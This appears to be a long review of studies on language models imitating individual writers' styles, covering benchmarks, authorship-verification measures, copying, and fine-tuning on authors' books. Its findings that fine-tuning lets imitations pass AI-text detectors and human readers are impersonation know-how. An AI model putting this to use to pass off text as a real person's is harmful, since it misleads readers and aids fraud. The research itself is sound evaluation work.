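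Summaries also have a disadvantage, since they leave out what kind of text the person wrote. One blogger's post was a list of links to entries from a year earlier. The summary called it a retrospective look at those entries, and the profile version opened with "Cheers!!!", continued with general thoughts about how time flies, and contained none of the links. Another blogger had quoted a poem by John Henry Newman. The summary described the post only as a reflection on a poem about reverence, and the model invented an anonymous poem in an old prayer book. These are failures of imitation in a sense, but a human ghostwriter with the same summaries might have failed in the same way.

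The writing samples can also leak if the generator copies from them, as Gemini 3 Pro did. The test should allow some overlap, using how often the person's own texts repeat one another as the baseline. A rate well above that baseline suggests that the model is reusing text, and a rate well below it suggests that the model has missed some of the person's stock phrases.

### Judges that reward following instructions

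The profile condition did much better than the others on traits. Its texts showed 54.2% of the traits that the judge looked for, compared with 42.7% for the bloggers' own posts. This is about 4 on the rescaled measure, which must be faulty, because an imitation can't be four times as much like a blogger as the blogger's own posts are.

The test is circular. One model wrote the profile by listing the most noticeable features of a blogger's style from their posts, and another model prepared the judge's questions in almost the same way. The generator was therefore instructed to display the features that the judge would check for. Sawant took the generator and the judge from different model families because models tend to favour their own output, but that doesn't remove the circularity when both steps pick out the same kind of feature.

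Real people also don't show all their habits in every post. Someone known for rhetorical questions may write several posts without one, while a model given a profile that mentions them can include one every time. A checklist of traits rewards this overuse, which is the mistake Jamie Starbuck made when imitating his wife's use of semicolons.

The checklist was unstable. For ten of the bloggers, Sawant had the judge extract the five traits three times and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.22, which means that two lists of five shared fewer than two traits on average. Sawant used one fixed list per blogger in the main experiment, so all conditions were scored against the same traits, but a different list might have produced a different ranking.

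The judge's direct verdict on authorship is no more reliable. It accepted 36% of the contrastive texts and 30% of the bloggers' real posts. Saying only that it accepted imitations as often as real posts would be accurate but very misleading, because it rejected 70% of the real posts. The comparison may also have favoured the imitations, since they shared a topic with the post beside them.

Better models than these mid-sized ones may not be better judges of style. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) collected human ratings of about 20,000 machine rewrites in ten languages, each meant to put one text into the style of another, and tested how well 32 automatic measures agreed with the raters. On style, the correlation with human ratings was only 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. The best of the 32 measures reached about 0.40. The same two models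 were much better at noticing when a rewrite had picked up unwanted content from the style sample, with correlations above 0.7.

### When the measures disagree

Across the 1,000 PersonalBench texts, the three main measures were almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.013 between LUAR and the trait score, 0.026 between LUAR and function words, and 0.067 between traits and function words. The profile condition did clearly best on traits and narrowly best on function words, but no condition stood out on LUAR. Someone who used only one of these measures would therefore have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

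Sawant takes the low correlations as evidence that the measures capture different things. That is probably right, but the correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. Sawant calculated them from individual texts, and LUAR is much less reliable with a single post than with five. The texts also hardly differed in their LUAR scores, which limits how strongly those scores can correlate with anything.

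Other studies find similar disagreement between measures. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic measures could identify which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a reference text. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and StyleDistance, a style embedding, both averaged 72.2% accuracy. But when the task was to tell two human authors apart, their results differed in 35% of cases.

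They also found that measures that work on human texts may not work on imitations. GPT-4.1 picked the right human author 80.7% of the time. When both candidates came from one language model, and only one had been written with a sample of the author's work, it picked that one 67.8% of the time. StyleDistance's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 57.5%, not far above guessing. Part of this drop may be due to the generator, because the scoring assumes that the text written with a sample is closer to the author, which would not hold if the generator ignored the sample.

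The wording of a judge's prompt matters too. Jangra and colleagues tried several versions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and its average accuracy ranged from 28.8% to 51.0%. The best version scored higher mainly because it didn't let the model answer "both" or "none", and even then the model was only about as accurate as guessing.

Combining measures can help when each picks up part of a person's style. Jangra and de Wynter scored measures on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average human rating and 1 is as good as a typical human rater. On style, the best single measure scored 0.43 and a combination of all the measures scored 0.78. But fitting the combination required human ratings in each language, which most studies of imitation don't have. The earlier study by Jangra and colleagues combined measures by voting, and its best combination was not reliably better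 than GPT-4.1 alone. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard, since the people in that study agreed on style only 64.1% of the time.

### Machine-made or simply unlike the target?

A LUAR score below the floor, such as a rescaled score of −0.9, has two possible explanations. The model may have failed to pick up the blogger's habits, or it may have picked up many of them but mixed in habits of its own that made the text unlike anything a human blogger would write.

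The second explanation is plausible because style embeddings can also reflect whether a machine wrote the text. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations*, found this even when they asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to write an Amazon review in the style of a particular reviewer. In Zeng and Nini's tests on emails from the company Enron, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher for GPT-4o's imitations than for real emails by other people.

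One way to separate the explanations is to compare the generated texts with one another. They all come from the same model, so a shared machine style can't explain why some pairs are more alike than others. In PersonalBench, texts generated for the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, compared with 0.858 for different bloggers. The AUC for telling the two kinds of pair apart was 0.918. So the model wrote differently for different bloggers, and LUAR could detect the difference.

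By this measure, even the model's imitations of two different bloggers were more alike (0.858) than two sets of posts by one real blogger (0.756). This is strong evidence that the model has a style of its own that the samples don't remove.

A model could give each blogger an invented quirk and use it consistently. Its texts would then be easy to sort by target but would resemble none of the real people, so they also need to be compared with real posts. In that comparison, the average similarity was 0.497 with the right blogger and 0.459 with a wrong one, and the AUC was only 0.632 (the paper gives 0.664 in one place). The model's texts were therefore closer to the right person's writing, but only slightly.

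The wrong-blogger figure also makes a useful alternative floor, because it already includes the machine style. Measured from 0.459 instead of 0.626, the average imitation scores

(0.497 − 0.459) / (0.756 − 0.459) ≈ 0.13

instead of about −1. Both numbers are correct. The negative one describes how the texts compare with human writing, and the positive one describes how far the model moved towards its target, given that it writes like a machine.

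Topic could account for some of this movement. The summaries came from the target's own posts, so the five imitations of a blogger who often wrote about religion were more likely to be about religion. The unpersonalised texts had a similarity of 0.484 with the right blogger, above the wrong-blogger average of 0.459, although the model had no information about the blogger except the topic of each post. Topic may also have inflated the AUC of 0.918. Calculating the AUC for the unpersonalised texts alone would test this, because any result above 0.5 must come from the summaries. The paper gives a range of 0.814 to 0.920 for comparisons among generated texts, but doesn't break it down by condition.

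In the April paper, Sawant argues that LUAR detects more than machine writing. The evidence is the AUC of 0.918 and LUAR's ability to tell models apart. Two sets of Qwen texts had a similarity of 0.918 and two sets of GLM-4 texts 0.839, but a Qwen set and a GLM-4 set only 0.753. This shows that LUAR responds to more than whether a machine wrote the text, but not how much of the gap below the human floor comes from failing to match the target author rather than from sounding like a machine. The similarity of 0.753 is almost exactly that between one blogger's own posts, so the two models' texts have a great deal in common.

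Some of what the models have in common may come from the format, since both wrote two or three paragraphs from a summary and the bloggers didn't. A human control would help. If other people's posts from the same summaries also fell below the floor, the task would be part of the cause.

Another option is to measure machine style separately. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) ran an AI-text detector, GPTZero, alongside three measures of whether a text matched its target. They first checked all four on writing by 400 people. Their verification models were right 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of text, and GPTZero classified at least 99% of the human texts correctly. Together, the two kinds of score can identify a text that matches its target but still looks machine-made.

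### How far the PersonalBench result reaches

PersonalBench tested mid-sized models compressed enough to run on a laptop. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen 3 32B. In a smaller trial on ten bloggers, GLM-4 32B scored between 0.417 and 0.576, depending on the condition. All of these scores were below the floor, but the best was about −0.4 when rescaled, so the choice of model seems to matter more than Qwen's nearly identical results suggest.

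Sawant's experiment on two models is too limited to support the paper's conclusion that a model's fingerprint is "indelible" and that prompting can't mask it. When Gupta and Ishihara tested commercial models with LUAR, Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly at the floor and Gemini 3 Pro scored above it, though copying explains much of Gemini's result. Those tests used longer texts by more consistent writers, so they don't show that the newer models would also do better on the blogs.

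The blogs are over twenty years old and the collection is public, so some of the posts may have been in the models' training data. They are also all one kind of writing in one language. The main result depends on a single embedding, LUAR, which was trained on Reddit comments rather than blogs, and no human readers judged the texts. PersonalBench is good evidence that these two models, with these prompts, produced texts that can be distinguished from the bloggers' own using LUAR. It is much weaker evidence about what a friend of the blogger would notice, or about what the best current models can do.

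### A checklist for a sound test

1. Choose private people whose writing is unlikely to be in the training data, and don't give the model any of the texts that will be used for scoring.
2. Give the model neutral summaries, and use the same topics for every target where possible.
3. Score the target's own texts, strangers' texts and the model's unpersonalised texts in the same way as the imitations, with the same length and genre.
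4. Reject any measure on which the unpersonalised texts pass or the imitations clearly outscore the real person.
5. Compare each imitation with its target and with other people, and compare the imitations with one another.
6. Check for copying, using the target's own repetition as the baseline, and report AI detection separately from the match with the target.
7. Use several measures that work in different ways. If one is a model judge, write its questions independently of the generator's instructions and repeat the test with different wording.

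## Imitating a person from samples in the prompt

The simplest way to imitate someone with a language model is to paste some of their writing into a prompt and ask for more in the same style. This takes no technical skill, so both fraudsters and ordinary users of writing assistants are likely to try it. When Sawant tested mid-sized models this way, their output resembled the target's writing less than other bloggers' writing did. Results in other studies range from almost complete failure to almost complete success, and much of the difference comes from how the studies measured imitation.

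### News, emails, forums and blogs

Wang and colleagues tested imitations of 400 people: 150 writers of Enron emails, 100 Reddit users, 100 bloggers and 50 journalists. GPT-4.1 first summarised each real text. Six other models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, then received the summary and five other texts by the same author, and wrote a new version of the text in that author's style. This produced about 40,000 texts per model. Four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone.

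To score the imitations, the researchers trained two kinds of classifier on human writing. The verification classifier compared an imitation with the real text that the summary was based on and predicted whether the same person wrote both. The attribution classifier ranked all the authors in the genre by how likely each was to have written the imitation, which succeeded if its target was among the top five. The ranges below span the results for the different models.

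| Genre | Verified, no samples | Verified, five samples | Target in top five, no samples | Target in top five, five samples | Target in top five, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% | 80% |
| Forums | 49–57% | 50–66% | 19% | 26–36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% | 96% |

The models scored very well on news articles, but they did almost as well without samples of the journalist's writing, which added only two to four percentage points to the verification score. An imitation and the real article report the same events, and each journalist tends to cover the same subjects, so the classifiers could recognise the author from the content. In emails, the samples doubled the attribution score. This is better evidence of imitation, although sample emails also mention colleagues and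 projects that may have helped the classifier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate structured writing better than informal writing, but this finding depends heavily on the choice of measure. On their two classifiers, verification was lowest for blogs and attribution was lowest for forums. A third measure reverses the ranking almost completely. The researchers built a profile of each author from features such as word categories and sentence patterns, then measured how often a text was closer to its target's profile than to other people's. In a follow-up with three models, blog imitations passed this test 83% of the time, about as often as real posts (82%). News imitations passed only 60% of the time, compared with 69% for real articles. Some of these features depend on content, so the summaries may have helped here too.

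The follow-up also tested how the number and topic of the samples affect imitation. Increasing the number from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, the target appeared in the top five 36% of the time, down from 69% with random samples. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show less of the author's range.

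On Reddit, samples about as long as the real text made the imitations look more human but less like the author. The share that the AI-text detector GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%, while the match with the author's profile fell from 72% to 57%.

### Four ways of asking

Better instructions might produce a closer imitation from the same samples. Zeng and Nini tested this on GPT-4o with emails by 76 Enron employees, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people. They used four different prompts, each asking the model to rewrite somebody else's text as if one of these people had written it.

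The simplest prompt contained one sentence of instructions and the samples. In the second, GPT-4o first wrote detailed instructions for itself, usually a checklist of the target's habits. The third told the model to act as an expert mimic and look at features such as punctuation, rare words and spelling mistakes. The most elaborate method, tree-of-thoughts prompting, had the model draft three plans, vote on them over five rounds, write five versions from the winning plan and vote again.

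None of these prompts helped consistently. Zeng and Nini scored the imitations with n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LambdaG and three neural networks, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem. They converted each score into a calibrated log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours the target as the author and negative if it favours somebody else. Nearly all the results were negative, whichever prompt the model received. The exception was AdHominem, whose scores stayed close to zero. Scores that low are almost no evidence either way, so they don't show that the imitations succeeded.

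The methods rejected tweets most confidently and emails least. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. GPT-4o therefore seems to have picked up a little of the targets' grammar, but far too little for its imitations to pass as their writing.

These results come from an old model and a fairly difficult task, since a rewritten text can retain the original writer's habits. They are still good evidence that better prompting alone was not enough to make GPT-4o imitate people well.

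### Why the imitations are too varied

LUAR, STAR and n-gram tracing sometimes rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini examined whether lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, could explain this. They cut all texts to the same length and measured lexical diversity in three ways.

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. Entropy also takes account of how evenly a text uses its words. If the different words make up shares p₁, p₂, …, pₙ of the text, the entropy is

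H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

This is low when a few words make up most of the text and high when many words occur about equally often. The last measure is the size of the text after compression. Compression programs store repeated passages only once, so a repetitive text gives a smaller file.

GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the targets' own writing on all three measures, in all three genres and with all four prompts. People reuse the same words and phrases, which helps make their writing recognisable. A model that avoids repetition will write fewer of the target's stock phrases, so n-gram tracing will produce fewer matches.

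This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zeng and Nini ran n-gram tracing on masked text, in which labels replace most nouns, verbs and adjectives. Using a wider range of those words can't directly lower the score, so the extra variety would have to be in function words or sentence patterns. But *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that models used less varied sentence constructions than journalists did, even though most of the models used a more varied mix of word types. Also, GPT-4o had only one source text to rewrite in each of Zeng and Nini's collections. If that text was unusually varied, all the imitations would probably be varied too.

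Other studies also found an unusual level of variety in machine text, but whether it is more or less varied than human text depends on the comparison. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 people. The models differed from people on all six measures of lexical diversity, and the two newest, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. Among the people, lexical diversity did not depend on education or on whether English was their first language. This makes it less likely that the models differed simply because they wrote like well-educated people.

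*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the opposite in collections of about eight million words, where the human text had the higher type-token ratio for single words and for sequences of up to four words. Both results can be true if a model avoids repeating itself within one email but uses much the same vocabulary across thousands of emails, while each person repeats themselves but differs from other people. An imitation could then be too varied to match one person, even though the model's output as a whole is too uniform to match a population.

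### Gemini's copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara had newer models write new reviews rather than rewrite someone else's text. They divided six reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers into two sets of three. Each model wrote from each set twice, once with a simple prompt and once with a complex one, which gave 400 reviews per model and 2,400 in all. The simple prompt contained little more than an instruction to learn the person's style. The complex prompt also listed aspects of style, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and prohibited copying. A review passed if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265. The last two columns show how many sentences were identical to one in the samples.

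| Model | Distance, simple prompt | Distance, complex prompt | Passed, simple | Passed, complex | Copied sentences, simple | Copied sentences, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.305 | 0.296 | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.385 | 0.370 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.448 | 0.450 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.466 | 0.451 | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.487 | 0.480 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
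| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.447 | 0.532 | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |

As in Zeng and Nini's study, longer instructions made little difference to most models' imitations. The exception was Grok, whose imitations were considerably worse with the complex prompt.

The customers themselves repeated 58 sentences between their own two sets across 300 reviews, or about one sentence for every five reviews. Each model's total covers 200 reviews. Gemini copied between three and four sentences per review. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek and Grok copied at about the human rate, and Claude and GPT 5.2 copied much less, although that prompt did not prohibit copying.

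Gemini also copied sentences with small changes. One customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". For each prompt, Gemini's reviews contained over 600 further sentences that were at least 85% identical to a sentence in the samples, compared with 55 in the human comparison.

Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's success. Their evidence supports this, because Gemini was the only model whose reviews came closer to the target when they shared more words with the samples. But the correlation was moderate (about −0.4), so it doesn't establish how much of the pass rate depends on copying. A more direct test would remove the copied sentences and score the reviews again. Claude, in second place, got closer to the targets than the remaining models while copying very little, which makes its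 result more impressive than its pass rate alone.

Some differences between the other models and people may be trivial. Gupta and Ishihara listed the words that best helped a classifier tell the models from the human reviewers, and most were contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Several contractions appear twice in the list, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, the models were recognisable partly by the type of apostrophe they used, which an impersonator could change with a single search and replace.

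### Which people were easier to imitate

The best predictor of success was how consistently the customer wrote. Gupta and Ishihara measured the average distance among each customer's six reviews and correlated it with the average distance of the imitations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking customers by consistency and by ease of imitation gives the same order. The correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and Grok. DeepSeek's correlation of 0.23 was not statistically significant.

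Customers with a distinctive style were not clearly easier or harder to imitate. How much a customer's style differed from the styles of the most similar other customers did not predict success for any model. A distinctive style therefore doesn't seem to protect people from imitation, though varying one's style might.

Part of the result for consistency may come from the method. If someone's reviews are widely scattered, any new text will tend to be further from them on average, whoever wrote it. Gupta and Ishihara avoided a similar problem with topic by measuring it without LUAR, but they used LUAR to measure both consistency and success. However, consistency could matter more in the general population than in their sample, because all 100 customers were unusually consistent and a relationship is usually harder to detect among people who are alike.

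### Models released since January 2026

Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at imitation than those in Gupta and Ishihara's study. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, collected texts from 81 people in genres where personal style matters, such as apologies, eulogies and wedding vows. Each person wrote two texts alone and produced four more by editing drafts from OpenAI's o4-mini. Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of each person's unaided texts as a sample and had the models write their own texts from scratch for the four editing tasks. The researchers kept the other unaided text for scoring.

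| Text compared with the person's unaided writing | LUAR similarity |
|---|---|
| o4-mini's draft | 0.498 |
| The draft after the person edited it | 0.546 |
| Claude Opus 4.7's imitation | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5's imitation | 0.649 |
| The person's other unaided text | 0.701 |

Maier and colleagues report that the two models closed 71% to 75% of the gap to the person's own writing. They measured this gap from o4-mini's draft rather than from the similarity between two strangers' texts. That similarity could be 0.64, in which case the imitations would be no closer to the target than a stranger's writing. The study also includes no texts that GPT-5.5 or Claude wrote without a sample, so the improvement could come from the sample or from newer models writing less like o4-mini even without one. The imitations were only about 150 words long, and LUAR is much less reliable on short texts.

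The result is still encouraging for the newer models in one respect, because their texts shared little wording with the samples. The kind of copying that helped Gemini 3 Pro is therefore unlikely to explain it.

The imitations also scored higher than the person's own edited draft in nearly four out of five tasks. But the people had to start from a draft in o4-mini's style, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is better at sounding like people than they are themselves. Baumler and colleagues found that the edited drafts remained closer to machine text than to the editors' unaided writing. The editors didn't seem to notice, and rated the drafts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing.

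Newer models still have default styles. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) lists habits that set each company's models apart in November 2026, such as GPT's one-line paragraphs in stories.

### A score of 99.9%

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, got far better results from much weaker models. They tested five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, on academic essays. When the models had only a statistical profile of the author, such as punctuation rates and common word pairs, their texts passed as the author's 3% to 7% of the time. This rose to between 68% and 95% with one paragraph by the author as a sample, and to between 91% and 100% with two. When the models continued an essay from its first half, between 96.9% and 100% of the continuations passed, including 99.9% for both Llama models.

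The main reason to doubt these figures is that the verification program may have learned to recognise topics rather than style. Jemama and Kumar trained it on same-author pairs made from the first and last 500 words of the same essay, and different-author pairs made from passages of different essays. Since the two parts of an essay also share a topic, the program could separate the pairs almost perfectly by topic alone.

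The program was well suited to matching texts by topic. It compared short sequences of characters, without masking content words, and used an embedding, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, designed to compare the meaning of texts. An essay about the French Revolution and a continuation of it would be close on both measures, whoever wrote the continuation. Jemama and Kumar report 97.5% accuracy for their program, but this doesn't rule out that it matched texts by topic, because they tested it on pairs of the same kind.

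Topic explains most of the results. Models that received only a profile could write about anything and nearly always failed, while models that continued an essay had to stay on its topic and nearly always passed. Topic explains the results with one sample paragraph less well, because the prompt told the models to choose a different topic. Either they didn't move far from the original topic or they picked up something of the author's wording or style. Checking the topics of those texts would help to show which.

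The experiment doesn't test continuations by another person or by a model that knows the essay's topic but has seen none of its text. If those also passed, the score would have little to do with imitation. In a similar control in Wang and colleagues' study, models given only a summary of the content produced news imitations that passed verification more than 93% of the time, which suggests that such continuations might pass here too.

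Continuing a text could still be easier than starting a new one, since the opening establishes the tone, tense and format. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the first 50 words of the real text, or the first fifth if that was shorter, to the five samples and scoring only what the model wrote after that. Verification rose from 68% to 73% on forums but fell from 19% to 15% on blogs and from 95% to 91% on emails. A short opening gives the model much less to go on than half an essay, but these results don't suggest that continuation alone makes imitation nearly perfect.

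Longer openings don't make machine text indistinguishable from human text either. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which models continued 500-word passages written by people. A classifier then had to identify the source as a human or one of six models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The experiment didn't test whether the continuations resembled the original author's writing, so it doesn't directly contradict Jemama and Kumar's score.

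Jemama and Kumar found something similar using perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. With GPT-2, an old model, perplexity averaged 29.5 for human essays and about 16 for machine-written ones. Machine-written texts that scored as closer matches on the verification test to the authors they imitated were no less predictable than the others.

This is compatible with the finding that machine text is more varied, because variety and predictability are different measures. A writer who replaces a repeated "important" with "significant" and then "crucial" makes the text more varied, yet each of those words is easy to predict. A person's odd favourite word makes the text less varied each time it returns, but may be hard for a general model to predict.

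### What depends on the genre, the model and the measure

Samples improved the average score in every study that also tested models without them. In Wang and colleagues' study, where the models always had a summary of the content, the gain was small for news, but the attribution scores for emails and blogs more than doubled. Adding more samples or using more elaborate prompts did not reliably improve the results. A user who pastes in a few texts and writes one sentence of instructions probably gets most of what prompting can achieve, at least with the models in these tests.

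Imitations of emails did relatively well in both Wang and colleagues' study and Zeng and Nini's, but both studies used emails from Enron, so they are not fully independent evidence that some genres are easier to imitate. The employees wrote about shared business in a fairly uniform style, so an imitation may pass more easily because their emails resemble one another, even if the model hasn't captured how any one employee writes.

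The choice of model matters more than the choice of prompt. In Gupta and Ishihara's study, the gap between Gemini and GPT 5.2 was more than ten times the effect of the complex prompt on either model. An earlier Gemini model, 2.0 Flash, also did best on forums and blogs in Wang and colleagues' main test. Checking the Gemini texts for copied sentences would help show whether Google's models are better at picking up style or just reuse more of the samples.

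The results depend most on how imitation is measured. Verification programs that can use content accepted most imitations of news articles and academic essays, while the programs that Zeng and Nini ran on masked text rejected nearly every imitation. Some of that difference comes from the different tasks and models. Scoring the same set of imitations with both kinds of program would show how much. This would be most useful for models such as GPT-5.5, which have not yet been tested with both a comparison to strangers' writing and a prompt without samples.

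## Fine-tuning on a person's writing, and what readers can tell

Expert readers strongly preferred human imitations of well-known authors to those by prompted models, but after researchers fine-tuned models on the authors' books, the readers preferred the models' imitations.

### What fine-tuning changes

During fine-tuning, a program gives the model an instruction and a real passage by the target, and checks how much probability the model assigned to each word that the target actually wrote. For a passage w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the error, or loss, is

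loss = −[log P(w₁ | instruction) + log P(w₂ | instruction, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | instruction, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this number, then moves on to the next passage. Suppose the target writes "anyhow" where the model would usually predict "however", and the model gives "anyhow" a probability of 0.02. That word adds 3.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.10, the word adds only 2.3. Since the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, the words the model would otherwise have chosen become less likely overall. Training therefore makes the model more likely to use the target's habitual wording and less likely to use its own.

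A prompt also shifts these probabilities, but only as far as the model can infer the style from a few samples. A habit that appears once every 5,000 words may be missing from the samples, or may appear once and seem more common than it is. The model can estimate how often the author does such things much more accurately from several books.

### An experiment with fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and machine imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Junot Díaz. The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all graduates or students of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

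For each author, three of these writers each wrote up to 450 words with the same content as a real passage. Their instructions included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, received the same instructions.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought the author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained each copy to produce the original passage from the description and the author's name. The training material excluded the passage that everyone had to imitate, but not the rest of the book it came from. The fine-tuned model may therefore have had more information about the characters and setting than a writer who had only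 20 samples.

Readers compared one human excerpt with one machine excerpt, without knowing which was which. To judge fidelity, they also read the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style and voice. To judge quality, they saw only the two imitations and chose the better written one. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees served as general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same experiment with 131 general readers, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

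| Judged on | Readers | Chose the prompted model | Chose the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Experts | about 29% | 74% |
| Fidelity | General readers | about 51% | 80% |
| Quality | Experts | about 27% | 58% |
| Quality | General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline numbers are odds ratios, which look more dramatic. For fidelity, the ratio for the fine-tuned models was 8.16 among experts and 16.65 among general readers. This doesn't mean that experts chose the machine eight times as often. If p is the probability of choosing the machine's excerpt, the paper divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human:

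odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

With p = 0.74, the odds of choosing the machine are 2.85 to 1, so experts chose the fine-tuned model nearly three times as often as the human writer. Squaring those odds gives about 8.1. The same formula, used in reverse, gives the approximate percentages for prompted models in the table.

For the typical author, fine-tuning raised the machine's share of the choices by 34 percentage points on fidelity and 13 on quality. The experts had a fairly modest preference for the fine-tuned models on quality.

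The fine-tuned models won more than half of the comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on fidelity and for 28 on quality. But general readers made 63 of every 72 judgements behind these counts, so the counts mostly reflect what general readers prefer.

Thousands of judgements rest on only 30 machine texts, one from each fine-tuned model, which weakens the experiment. The researchers generated a new text when the first one copied the original passage or left out required content, and had GPT-4o correct mistakes in grammar and logic. The human writers apparently got no such help. These steps probably don't explain a 74% preference, but they make the comparison somewhat unfair to the writers, especially on quality.

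### What the readers noticed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers and experts gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a text was easy to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. This may be why general readers already preferred the prompted models on quality, since those models write clearly and smoothly by default.

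The excerpts in the style of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte show how fine-tuning changed the experts' preferences. In each excerpt, a man comes out as gay by email and receives mild replies. Prompted GPT-4o compared his draft subject lines to tarot cards and the weeks that followed to overcooked spaghetti, and it explained the point of the story in the last line. All three experts preferred the human version. The fine-tuned model wrote a profane, jokey account full of internet slang, and all three preferred it to the same human text.

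Fine-tuning also made the texts much harder for AI detectors to recognise. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' texts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned texts (3%). GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted models' texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any of the human texts. The prompts included 20 samples of the author's writing, so this is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove a default style that remains when a model is only given samples.

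Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers changed their minds because fine-tuning removed signs of machine writing such as clichés. To measure these, they had a language model list the clichés in each text, kept the ones that two of the researchers independently agreed on, and calculated their share of the text's words. Among experts, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detector score and rejection when the model was prompted, and almost none of it after fine-tuning. This supports their explanation only in part, because even with two other features added, the share was about a quarter, which leaves most of the link unexplained.

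The experiment also doesn't show whether fine-tuning teaches a model the author's habits or only stops it from sounding like a chatbot. Readers might judge the model's text more faithful for the second reason alone if the human imitation it is compared with is only moderately good. One way to separate these effects would be to have a model fine-tuned on Murakami imitate Atwood. If readers still preferred its text to the human imitation, much of the gain would have little to do with Atwood.

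Some of the texts do suggest that the models learned about the individual author. In the test on Junot Díaz, whose narrators mix Spanish and English slang, the prompted model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote sentimental metaphors about broken trust. The fine-tuned model used Spanish slang, asides in brackets and a joking tone, and the experts mentioned these features when they chose it.

Copying explains little of the result. For five authors, including Tulathimutte, the researchers found no phrases in the generated text that also appeared in the author's books. The highest overlap was 10.2% of the words, for Kazuo Ishiguro. For Colson Whitehead, two shared phrases totaled 30 words, which is more copying than the paper's term "non-verbatim" suggests. Some of the shared words were also in the instructions. Comparing an author's own books with each other would help show how much overlap is normal.

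### How much text and money it takes

The writers' published work ranged from two books by Tulathimutte to 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of text made almost no difference to how often readers preferred the machine's writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues put a typical book at 50,000 to 80,000 words, so two books would provide roughly 100,000 to 160,000 words, which was apparently enough.

The researchers didn't test whether a few thousand words would also be enough, because every author had more text than that. The training procedure may also have hidden some of the benefit of more text. The researchers made three training passes over most authors' books, but only one over those of Murakami, Atwood, Ishiguro and Salman Rushdie, who had published the most. This reduced the difference in total training between authors with many books and authors with few.

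GPT-4o's pretraining data probably also included text by or about these authors, and every fine-tuning instruction included the author's name. A model pretrained without such text might need more fine-tuning text.

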